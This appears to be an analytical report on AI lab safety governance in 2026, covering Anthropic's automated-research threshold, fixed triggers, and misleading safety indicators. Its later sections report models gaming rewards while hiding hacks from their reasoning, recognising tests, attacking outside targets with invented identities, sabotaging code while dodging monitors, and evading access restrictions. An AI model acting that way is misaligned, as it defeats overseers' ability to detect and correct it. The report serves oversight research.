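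### What doubling the pace means

Progress in AI multiplies, so doubling the rate of progress means squaring the yearly factor. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold a year:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold growth

doubled pace: 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in one year

A year of 81-fold growth brings as much progress as two normal years of 9-fold growth. Reading "double" as 18-fold growth would set the limit far too low.

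AI research mostly improves algorithms, so algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than total progress does. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

Researchers would have to speed up even more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Algorithmic progress then grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times at first, rising to perhaps ten as the easy discoveries run out. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

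These figures are rough and would change a lot under a different assumption about experiments, but they show why Anthropic's April clarification mattered. If the threshold had meant doubling researchers' productivity, a company could have crossed it long before the pace of progress doubled.

### Anthropic's attempts to measure it in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in its first Risk Report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

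*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the August Risk Report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

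METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low but said those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

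METR also made its own estimate, which Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the project, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

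With a range that wide, the burden of proof matters more than the exact threshold of two. Suppose the range stays equally wide in proportion to the estimate. A company that acts only once it can show the pace has doubled would wait until its central estimate reached about 3.1, when the bottom of the range would be 2. A company that acts as soon as it can't rule out a doubling would do so at about 1.3, when the top of the range would be 2. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which part of the range has to reach 2.

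Anthropic made its decision in a securities filing. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. On November 9, in the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that the model didn't meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress.

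Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, because the policy lets Anthropic act on the progress it expects. This is sensible because much of the evidence lags. A model's test scores show how fast research was going while the company was building the model. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic kept METR from publishing its forecasts for future models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a real concern for this risk.

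### What crossing the threshold requires

When Anthropic crosses the research threshold, its plan calls for ambitious security projects, regular checks of Claude's behaviour, and logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching the logs for signs of trouble. It also aims to get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a version of the jailbreak goal, limited to chemical and biological weapons, as complete on October 6, almost three months early.

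The February 2026 roadmap set later dates for other work. Anthropic aimed to be "moving towards" complete logging by January 1, 2027, and to have improved its security across the board by July. It expected that automated research might arrive as early as the start of 2027, but it declared the threshold met in November 2026, so some safeguards were due after the event they were meant to prepare for. An if-then commitment would have forced the company to speed up this work or pause.

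It is also unclear which duties the November finding triggered. Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the research threshold. But in November it declared the threshold met without naming a model that had crossed it, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the duty to get a review hadn't yet begun.

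### The case for binding the company in advance

A fixed trigger is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, because managers then have the strongest reason to find an argument for continuing. Mowshowitz makes this objection to the new approach in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that a company can always convince itself with a safety case if the launch matters enough. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong, and no step in the policy blocks a release until someone has approved that argument. Its executives normally make the decision, although the board must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

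Anthropic's experience gives some support to fixed triggers. The company describes the pressure its old policy created to finish safeguards as a success. The ASL-3 protections are the best example, because Anthropic had to have them ready when it could no longer rule out that a model needed them. Anthropic designed the roadmap to keep some of that pressure, but a public goal creates less of it because missing one is only embarrassing.

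GovAI adds that the promise gave Anthropic a reason not to release a model without adequate safeguards, because journalists and perhaps regulators would have noticed. An actual pause would also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptably high and defends the release would probably get much less attention.

Some people had relied on the old promise when they decided where to work or whether to support the company. Critics recalled Anthropic employees telling them that the policy bound the company, and argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment when it becomes inconvenient. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he said he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally.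 He added that his earlier writing on if-then commitments had discussed escape clauses and was aimed mainly at regulation.

That reply reasonably defends Karnofsky's consistency, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. Few people would have learned of the exception from a footnote if employees were describing the policy as binding. GovAI, which largely accepts Anthropic's reasons for the change, also thinks the company failed to correct the impression that the policy was binding.

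### The case for deciding later

Capability tests go out of date quickly. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy with ones it considered better, and then had to disclose that, on one reading, it should have amended the policy first. Rules shouldn't punish a company for improving its tests. A separate problem was that the old replication threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards for an ability that Anthropic later judged didn't need them.

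A trigger with serious consequences can also bias a developer's assessment of whether it has been crossed. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that it had an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed, since each declaration could lead to a very expensive upgrade or a pause. Critics responded that if the company can't measure honestly when a pause is at stake, outsiders have little reason to trust it to judge its own safety arguments.

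The November declaration partly tests Anthropic's argument that companies will declare thresholds met more honestly if doing so triggers fewer automatic consequences. The company declared this threshold met while its evidence was still uncertain, and no automatic pause was attached, which fits the argument. But Anthropic made the declaration in a filing to sell shares, where the law penalises misleading statements, so fear of investors' lawsuits may explain it just as well. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

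Three weeks later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy's plan for the research threshold includes no such pause, so this is good evidence that a company can stop something expensive without a rule that forces it to. But the main danger of automated research comes from models working inside the company, and a pause in general release doesn't by itself stop that work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, Amodei (2026) writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Anthropic was willing in November 2026, but its policy doesn't ensure that it will be willing next time.

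The remaining argument for judgement is that one developer's pause may not reduce total risk if less careful developers carry on. GovAI finds this convincing and concludes that being honest about constraints is better than making a promise the company wouldn't keep. But Anthropic could also have made smaller promises that it could keep without having to stop while others continued. GovAI suggests minimum staffing for the safety goals, or the board's consent before any release above a stated level of capability.

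### What happened when banks had fixed triggers

US bank regulators have worked with fixed triggers since the early 1990s. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, they let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. In 1991 Congress responded with a system called prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to act when a bank's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) falls below set levels. The table uses one of the four capital ratios that regulators check.

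| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Limits on some risky ways of raising deposits |
| Undercapitalised | Under 4% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 3% | Stronger measures, such as a forced sale of shares or a merger |
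| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a stricter measure of capital | Seizure within 90 days, unless regulators document why another action would be better |

The financial crisis tested these rules. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Bank Regulation* (2011) that every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that never went through the process. Regulators still saw benefits, including more orderly closures and an incentive for banks to raise capital before they reached a limit.

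The triggers came late mainly because capital is a lagging indicator. A bank may make bad loans for years before it records the losses. The office recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that would force them to act earlier.

A bank can also fail without reaching any trigger, as Silicon Valley Bank did in March 2023. In its last annual accounts, it had far more capital than the top category requires, because its capital ratios left out most of the losses on bonds it hadn't sold. Depositors then withdrew $42 billion in one day.

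The banking evidence shows that a binding rule can't trigger action until its indicator moves. It doesn't favour judgement over rules, since regulators' judgement had failed badly in the 1980s. For AI research, the earliest indicators are forecasts and staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, and both take a lot of judgement to interpret. A company that wants an early trigger therefore has to accept some discretion in interpreting the indicator, even if it fixes the response in advance. Anthropic can also amend its own policy, with executives proposing changes and the board approving them, whereas banks can't amend the law that binds them.

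### An automatic pause with a recorded override

The 90-day rule for the weakest banks combines a fixed trigger with judgement. Regulators seize the bank by default and must write down their reasons if they do something else. Similarly, an AI company could commit in advance to a pause and let its directors lift it.

For automated research, closer review could begin when the company can no longer rule out a doubled pace. Given METR's range, this would happen at a central estimate of about 1.3. The pause could begin at 1.5, halfway between the normal pace and a doubling. The company would then start no larger training runs and would stop letting its newest models do large-scale research on their own until the planned safeguards were ready. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could together lift the pause for up to 60 days at a time, but they would have to publish their reasons, any dissent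 and the conditions for the next review. An outside evaluator with the unredacted evidence would state publicly whether it supports those reasons. The 1.5 threshold and the 60-day limit are judgements.

Anthropic's August estimate of just under two would have triggered this pause. The directors might have lifted it the same day, since METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low. They could have argued, as the old exception allowed, that competitors would continue regardless. Either way, the public would have had a decision with reasons in August. Instead, it learned of the threshold in November, almost three months later. At double the usual pace, that delay equals nearly six months of ordinary progress.

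Directors under commercial pressure may lift every pause. Publishing the overrides makes this visible, and requiring the Trust's agreement as well as the board's makes it harder. A company could also allow an override to be renewed only once, after which the pause must run until the safeguards are ready. That would bring back a strict trigger while giving the directors up to 120 days first to find out whether the alarm was false.

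The directors could also avoid the override by changing the rule. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so it could raise the limit from 1.5 to 2.5 in the same week it gets a reading of 1.6. To prevent this, any change that weakens a trigger should take effect only after 90 days' public notice and not apply to readings the company already has.

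## Indicators that stay green while risk grows

Even a trigger that nobody can weaken does nothing if its indicator stays below the limit while the danger grows. This can happen when a test is saturated, when staff are afraid to speak up, when managers soften bad news on its way to the board, when a team or a training process improves the number without reducing the risk, or when models behave better in tests than in real use.

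### Watermelon reporting at Crossrail

In watermelon reporting, status reports are green on the outside while the work beneath is red. One of the best-documented examples is Crossrail, a project to build a railway under central London. Crossrail Ltd, the company in charge, planned to open the central section in December 2018 but announced on August 31 of that year that it would miss the date. The section opened in 2022. The National Audit Office's *Completing Crossrail* (2019) put the available funding at £17.6 billion, up from £14.8 billion in 2010.

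In 2009, Crossrail's two public sponsors, Transport for London (TfL) and the Department for Transport, hired a team from the engineering firm Jacobs to work inside Crossrail Ltd and check its progress independently. The London Assembly's *Derailed* (2019) found that Jacobs reported significant risks to the opening date as early as January 2018, but that the sponsors accepted Crossrail Ltd's assurances instead. Jacobs raised the risks with TfL at least four times, according to Rail Technology Magazine's summary of the findings, but the message had changed from "high risk" to "on target" by the time it reached the mayor.

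The Assembly blamed TfL's commissioner for diluting the warnings. According to TaxiPoint (2019), TfL denied that anyone there had kept information from the mayor and blamed Crossrail Ltd's former managers. The sponsors had the warning about seven months before the public did.

The Department for Transport's *Sponsoring a Major Project* (2024), a later official review, describes two problems at Crossrail Ltd that didn't require anyone to alter a report. The company's "can do" culture discouraged junior staff and contractors from raising problems. The company's performance indicators also focused on construction at first, although it still had a huge amount of work to do connecting and testing the railway's systems. If construction is 60% of a project and is 95% complete, and testing is the other 40% and is 10% complete, an indicator that covers only construction reads 95% while the whole project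 is 61% complete.

There is no public evidence of watermelon reporting on AI companies' internal dashboards, but outsiders haven't seen those dashboards and can't rule it out. The closest public case is the agents' message board at OpenAI, which some staff had seen weeks before the leaders of the response understood it. A warning was lost, but nothing public suggests that anyone had made a bad reading look good.

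### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

An indicator becomes less useful when people work to improve the number rather than the thing it measures. For example, a team can lower its bypass rate by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Training can distort an indicator in the same way without anyone intending it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened at Google. The company was penalising a model for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. It accidentally applied the penalty to the model's chain of thought as well, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by not writing about its shortcuts.

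*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that didn't contribute to any product.

| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in its solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that it didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

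The model was cheating more, but a board that saw only the first row would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. It might then have extended the penalty to larger runs and cut back the checks on finished work.

The 61% fall is misleading, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start, and that 26% more signs of hacking means 26% more hacks. The hacks it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% fall would then have come from the model using fewer telltale words rather than openly discussing fewer hacks.

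In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though one small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already warned about this risk in March 2025. Their paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, showed that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating by reading its chain of thought, but that under enough training pressure, models learned to hide their intent. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz drew a rule from this finding, that developers should never train a model on the signal they use to detect its misbehaviour.

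Google says it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so this run accidentally broke the company's own practice. Since a policy alone is not enough, a company could also count the training runs in which any grader can read the model's reasoning, with a target of zero.

### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and found that the model often wrote that it was being evaluated. OpenAI reported that Astra did this in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo, which had only three days to test the model, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

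Recognition can make a model look safer even if its behaviour in real use never changes. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves 2% of the time otherwise:

measured misbehaviour = share of tests the model doesn't recognise × 2%

A model might misbehave 2% of the time with customers but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, the measured misbehaviour rate is 1%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of its tests, the measured rate falls to 0.2%. The board would see a fivefold improvement, although the rate for customers would still be 2%.

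There is some evidence that Astra's improvement isn't only due to recognising tests. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and simulated how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would continue them. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's output mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if neither model misbehaved in those tasks, the difference would explain only about a 7% fall in flags, while OpenAI measured a 53% fall. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's output mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

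This comparison can't account for a model that recognises a test but doesn't write that it has. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the release, argues that some of Astra's apparently better-aligned behaviour could be a warning sign.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. In some cases, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to get the code accepted. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

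Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, these results overstate the danger. But AISI pointed out that in real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions. A board therefore shouldn't dismiss a bad result just because the model wrote that it was in a test.

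### Why a monitor needs its own indicator

OpenAI's monitor found those 34 and 73 cases by judging the models' chains of thought, and Astra's are harder to judge. In non-adversarial tests, Astra tended to write shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes almost none, and often left out the evidence a monitor needed. Monitors that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that saw only actions did better, but this was partly misleading because in one test both models stole the same confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them more clumsily.

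Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 managed this 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When a tester told Astra to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

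That question was easy enough to answer without written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a harder task inside unrelated text, although the same commentary doubts that the evidence justifies OpenAI's confidence. This limit offers less protection than it used to, because Astra can do more than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

OpenAI doesn't know why Astra's control increased so much. It is fairly confident it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, so a company can avoid Google's mistake and still end up with a model that is hard to monitor.

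As with misuse reports, the number of flags depends on the number of real cases and the share that the monitor catches. If the monitor catches 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious cases but only 37% of Astra's, Sol's 73 flags and Astra's 34 represent about 91 and 92 real cases, and Astra is no better. The catch rate probably didn't drop that much, because Astra also did better in tests that checked its actions directly. But a smaller drop could explain part of the improvement, and the board can't tell how much without knowing the monitor's catch rate for each model.

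A company can measure the catch rate by staging cases, as it can for misuse. One OpenAI test asks a model to do a normal coding task and secretly sabotage a copy of an internal service. A monitor designed for the test caught nearly all the sabotage when it could see everything the model did. But the model Astra sometimes kept OpenAI's regular monitoring system from giving the sabotage the top-priority rating, which pages the security team.

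For each new model, the board could receive the monitor's results on 200 staged acts of sabotage and 200 harmless runs. The harmless runs are needed because a monitor that flags everything would catch all the sabotage. The trigger level could be a catch rate of 90% and the limit 75%. Below the limit, the company would stop treating a low number of flags as evidence that a model is safe to release, and would tell the board's safety committee within five working days. These numbers are judgements. A catch rate of 90% on 200 cases has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

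OpenAI has similarly promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it didn't give the limit. It should set one soon. *Astra is hard to monitor*, another outside commentary, predicts that within a year, monitoring of written reasoning will very probably no longer be able to do the job it does now.

Checking can mostly stop at the catch rate because the testers staged the sabotage and know the right answers. They still have to make the cases realistic, which OpenAI does by starting from real coding sessions, and add new kinds of test as models change. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for it didn't exist yet.

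### Which remedies work

Independent testers are most useful when they write new tests. Astra never attacked forbidden targets in OpenAI's own test, which used hard hacking tasks. AISI built a new simulation based on recent real incidents, and there Astra attacked such targets in 12% of runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet. The tests differ too much for one result to refute the other, but a board that saw only OpenAI's result would have seen a misleadingly clean record.

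Crossrail's sponsors missed the problem despite having an independent reviewer, because nobody had to act on the reviewer's warnings. The London Assembly recommended that sponsors decide at the outset how they will respond to a reviewer's recommendations, which amounts to an escalation rule. The Department for Transport's review adds that reviewers should examine the source data, and that projects should periodically bring in new people to prevent groupthink.

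Hidden tests keep a model from learning the answers in training. Gray Swan, a security company, runs a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that covers 78 model releases, but it keeps the test questions private. A company can get a similar benefit by writing tests after training ends. OpenAI did this with a test of whether models respect warnings and access restrictions. Astra tried to get around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is more convincing because Astra couldn't have trained on the test. But a model can still recognise a new test if the setting looks artificial, so companies should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested.

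Pairing indicators can expose one that has improved for the wrong reason. In Google's run, the penalty reduced mentions of hacking while signs of hacking in the solutions increased, so a board with both figures would have seen the problem. The two measurements should come from different evidence, and ideally from different teams. Two monitors reading the chain of thought would both have missed the hacks that the model didn't mention there.

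Raw data helps when a colour or a total hides something important. Astra had fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Those searches matter because the agents that broke into Hugging Face used a leaked access token. But someone still has to act on the data. The National Audit Office's *Crossrail progress update* found that contractors met only 30% of their milestones on average in 2019 and early 2020, while Crossrail Ltd kept planning for higher productivity.

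Direct access to the board lets testers bypass managers who might soften a warning. If a result passes through four managers and each has an 80% chance of passing it on intact, it reaches the board intact only 41% of the time. Jacobs could report to Crossrail's sponsors, but its warnings still had to go through TfL to reach the mayor. A head of testing could meet the board's safety committee every quarter without other executives in the room. No public evidence shows how well this works at an AI company, but it would take little effort to try.

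The evidence on pay is weaker. The London Assembly criticised the bonuses of Crossrail's executives and recommended that chief executives' pay reflect progress towards successful delivery. That could backfire if the executives report their own progress, since they would earn more by exaggerating it. An AI company should at least avoid paying people more when a risk reading is lower if they can influence that reading. It could instead reward testers for accuracy, judged a year later by how well their readings matched outside test results and real incidents.
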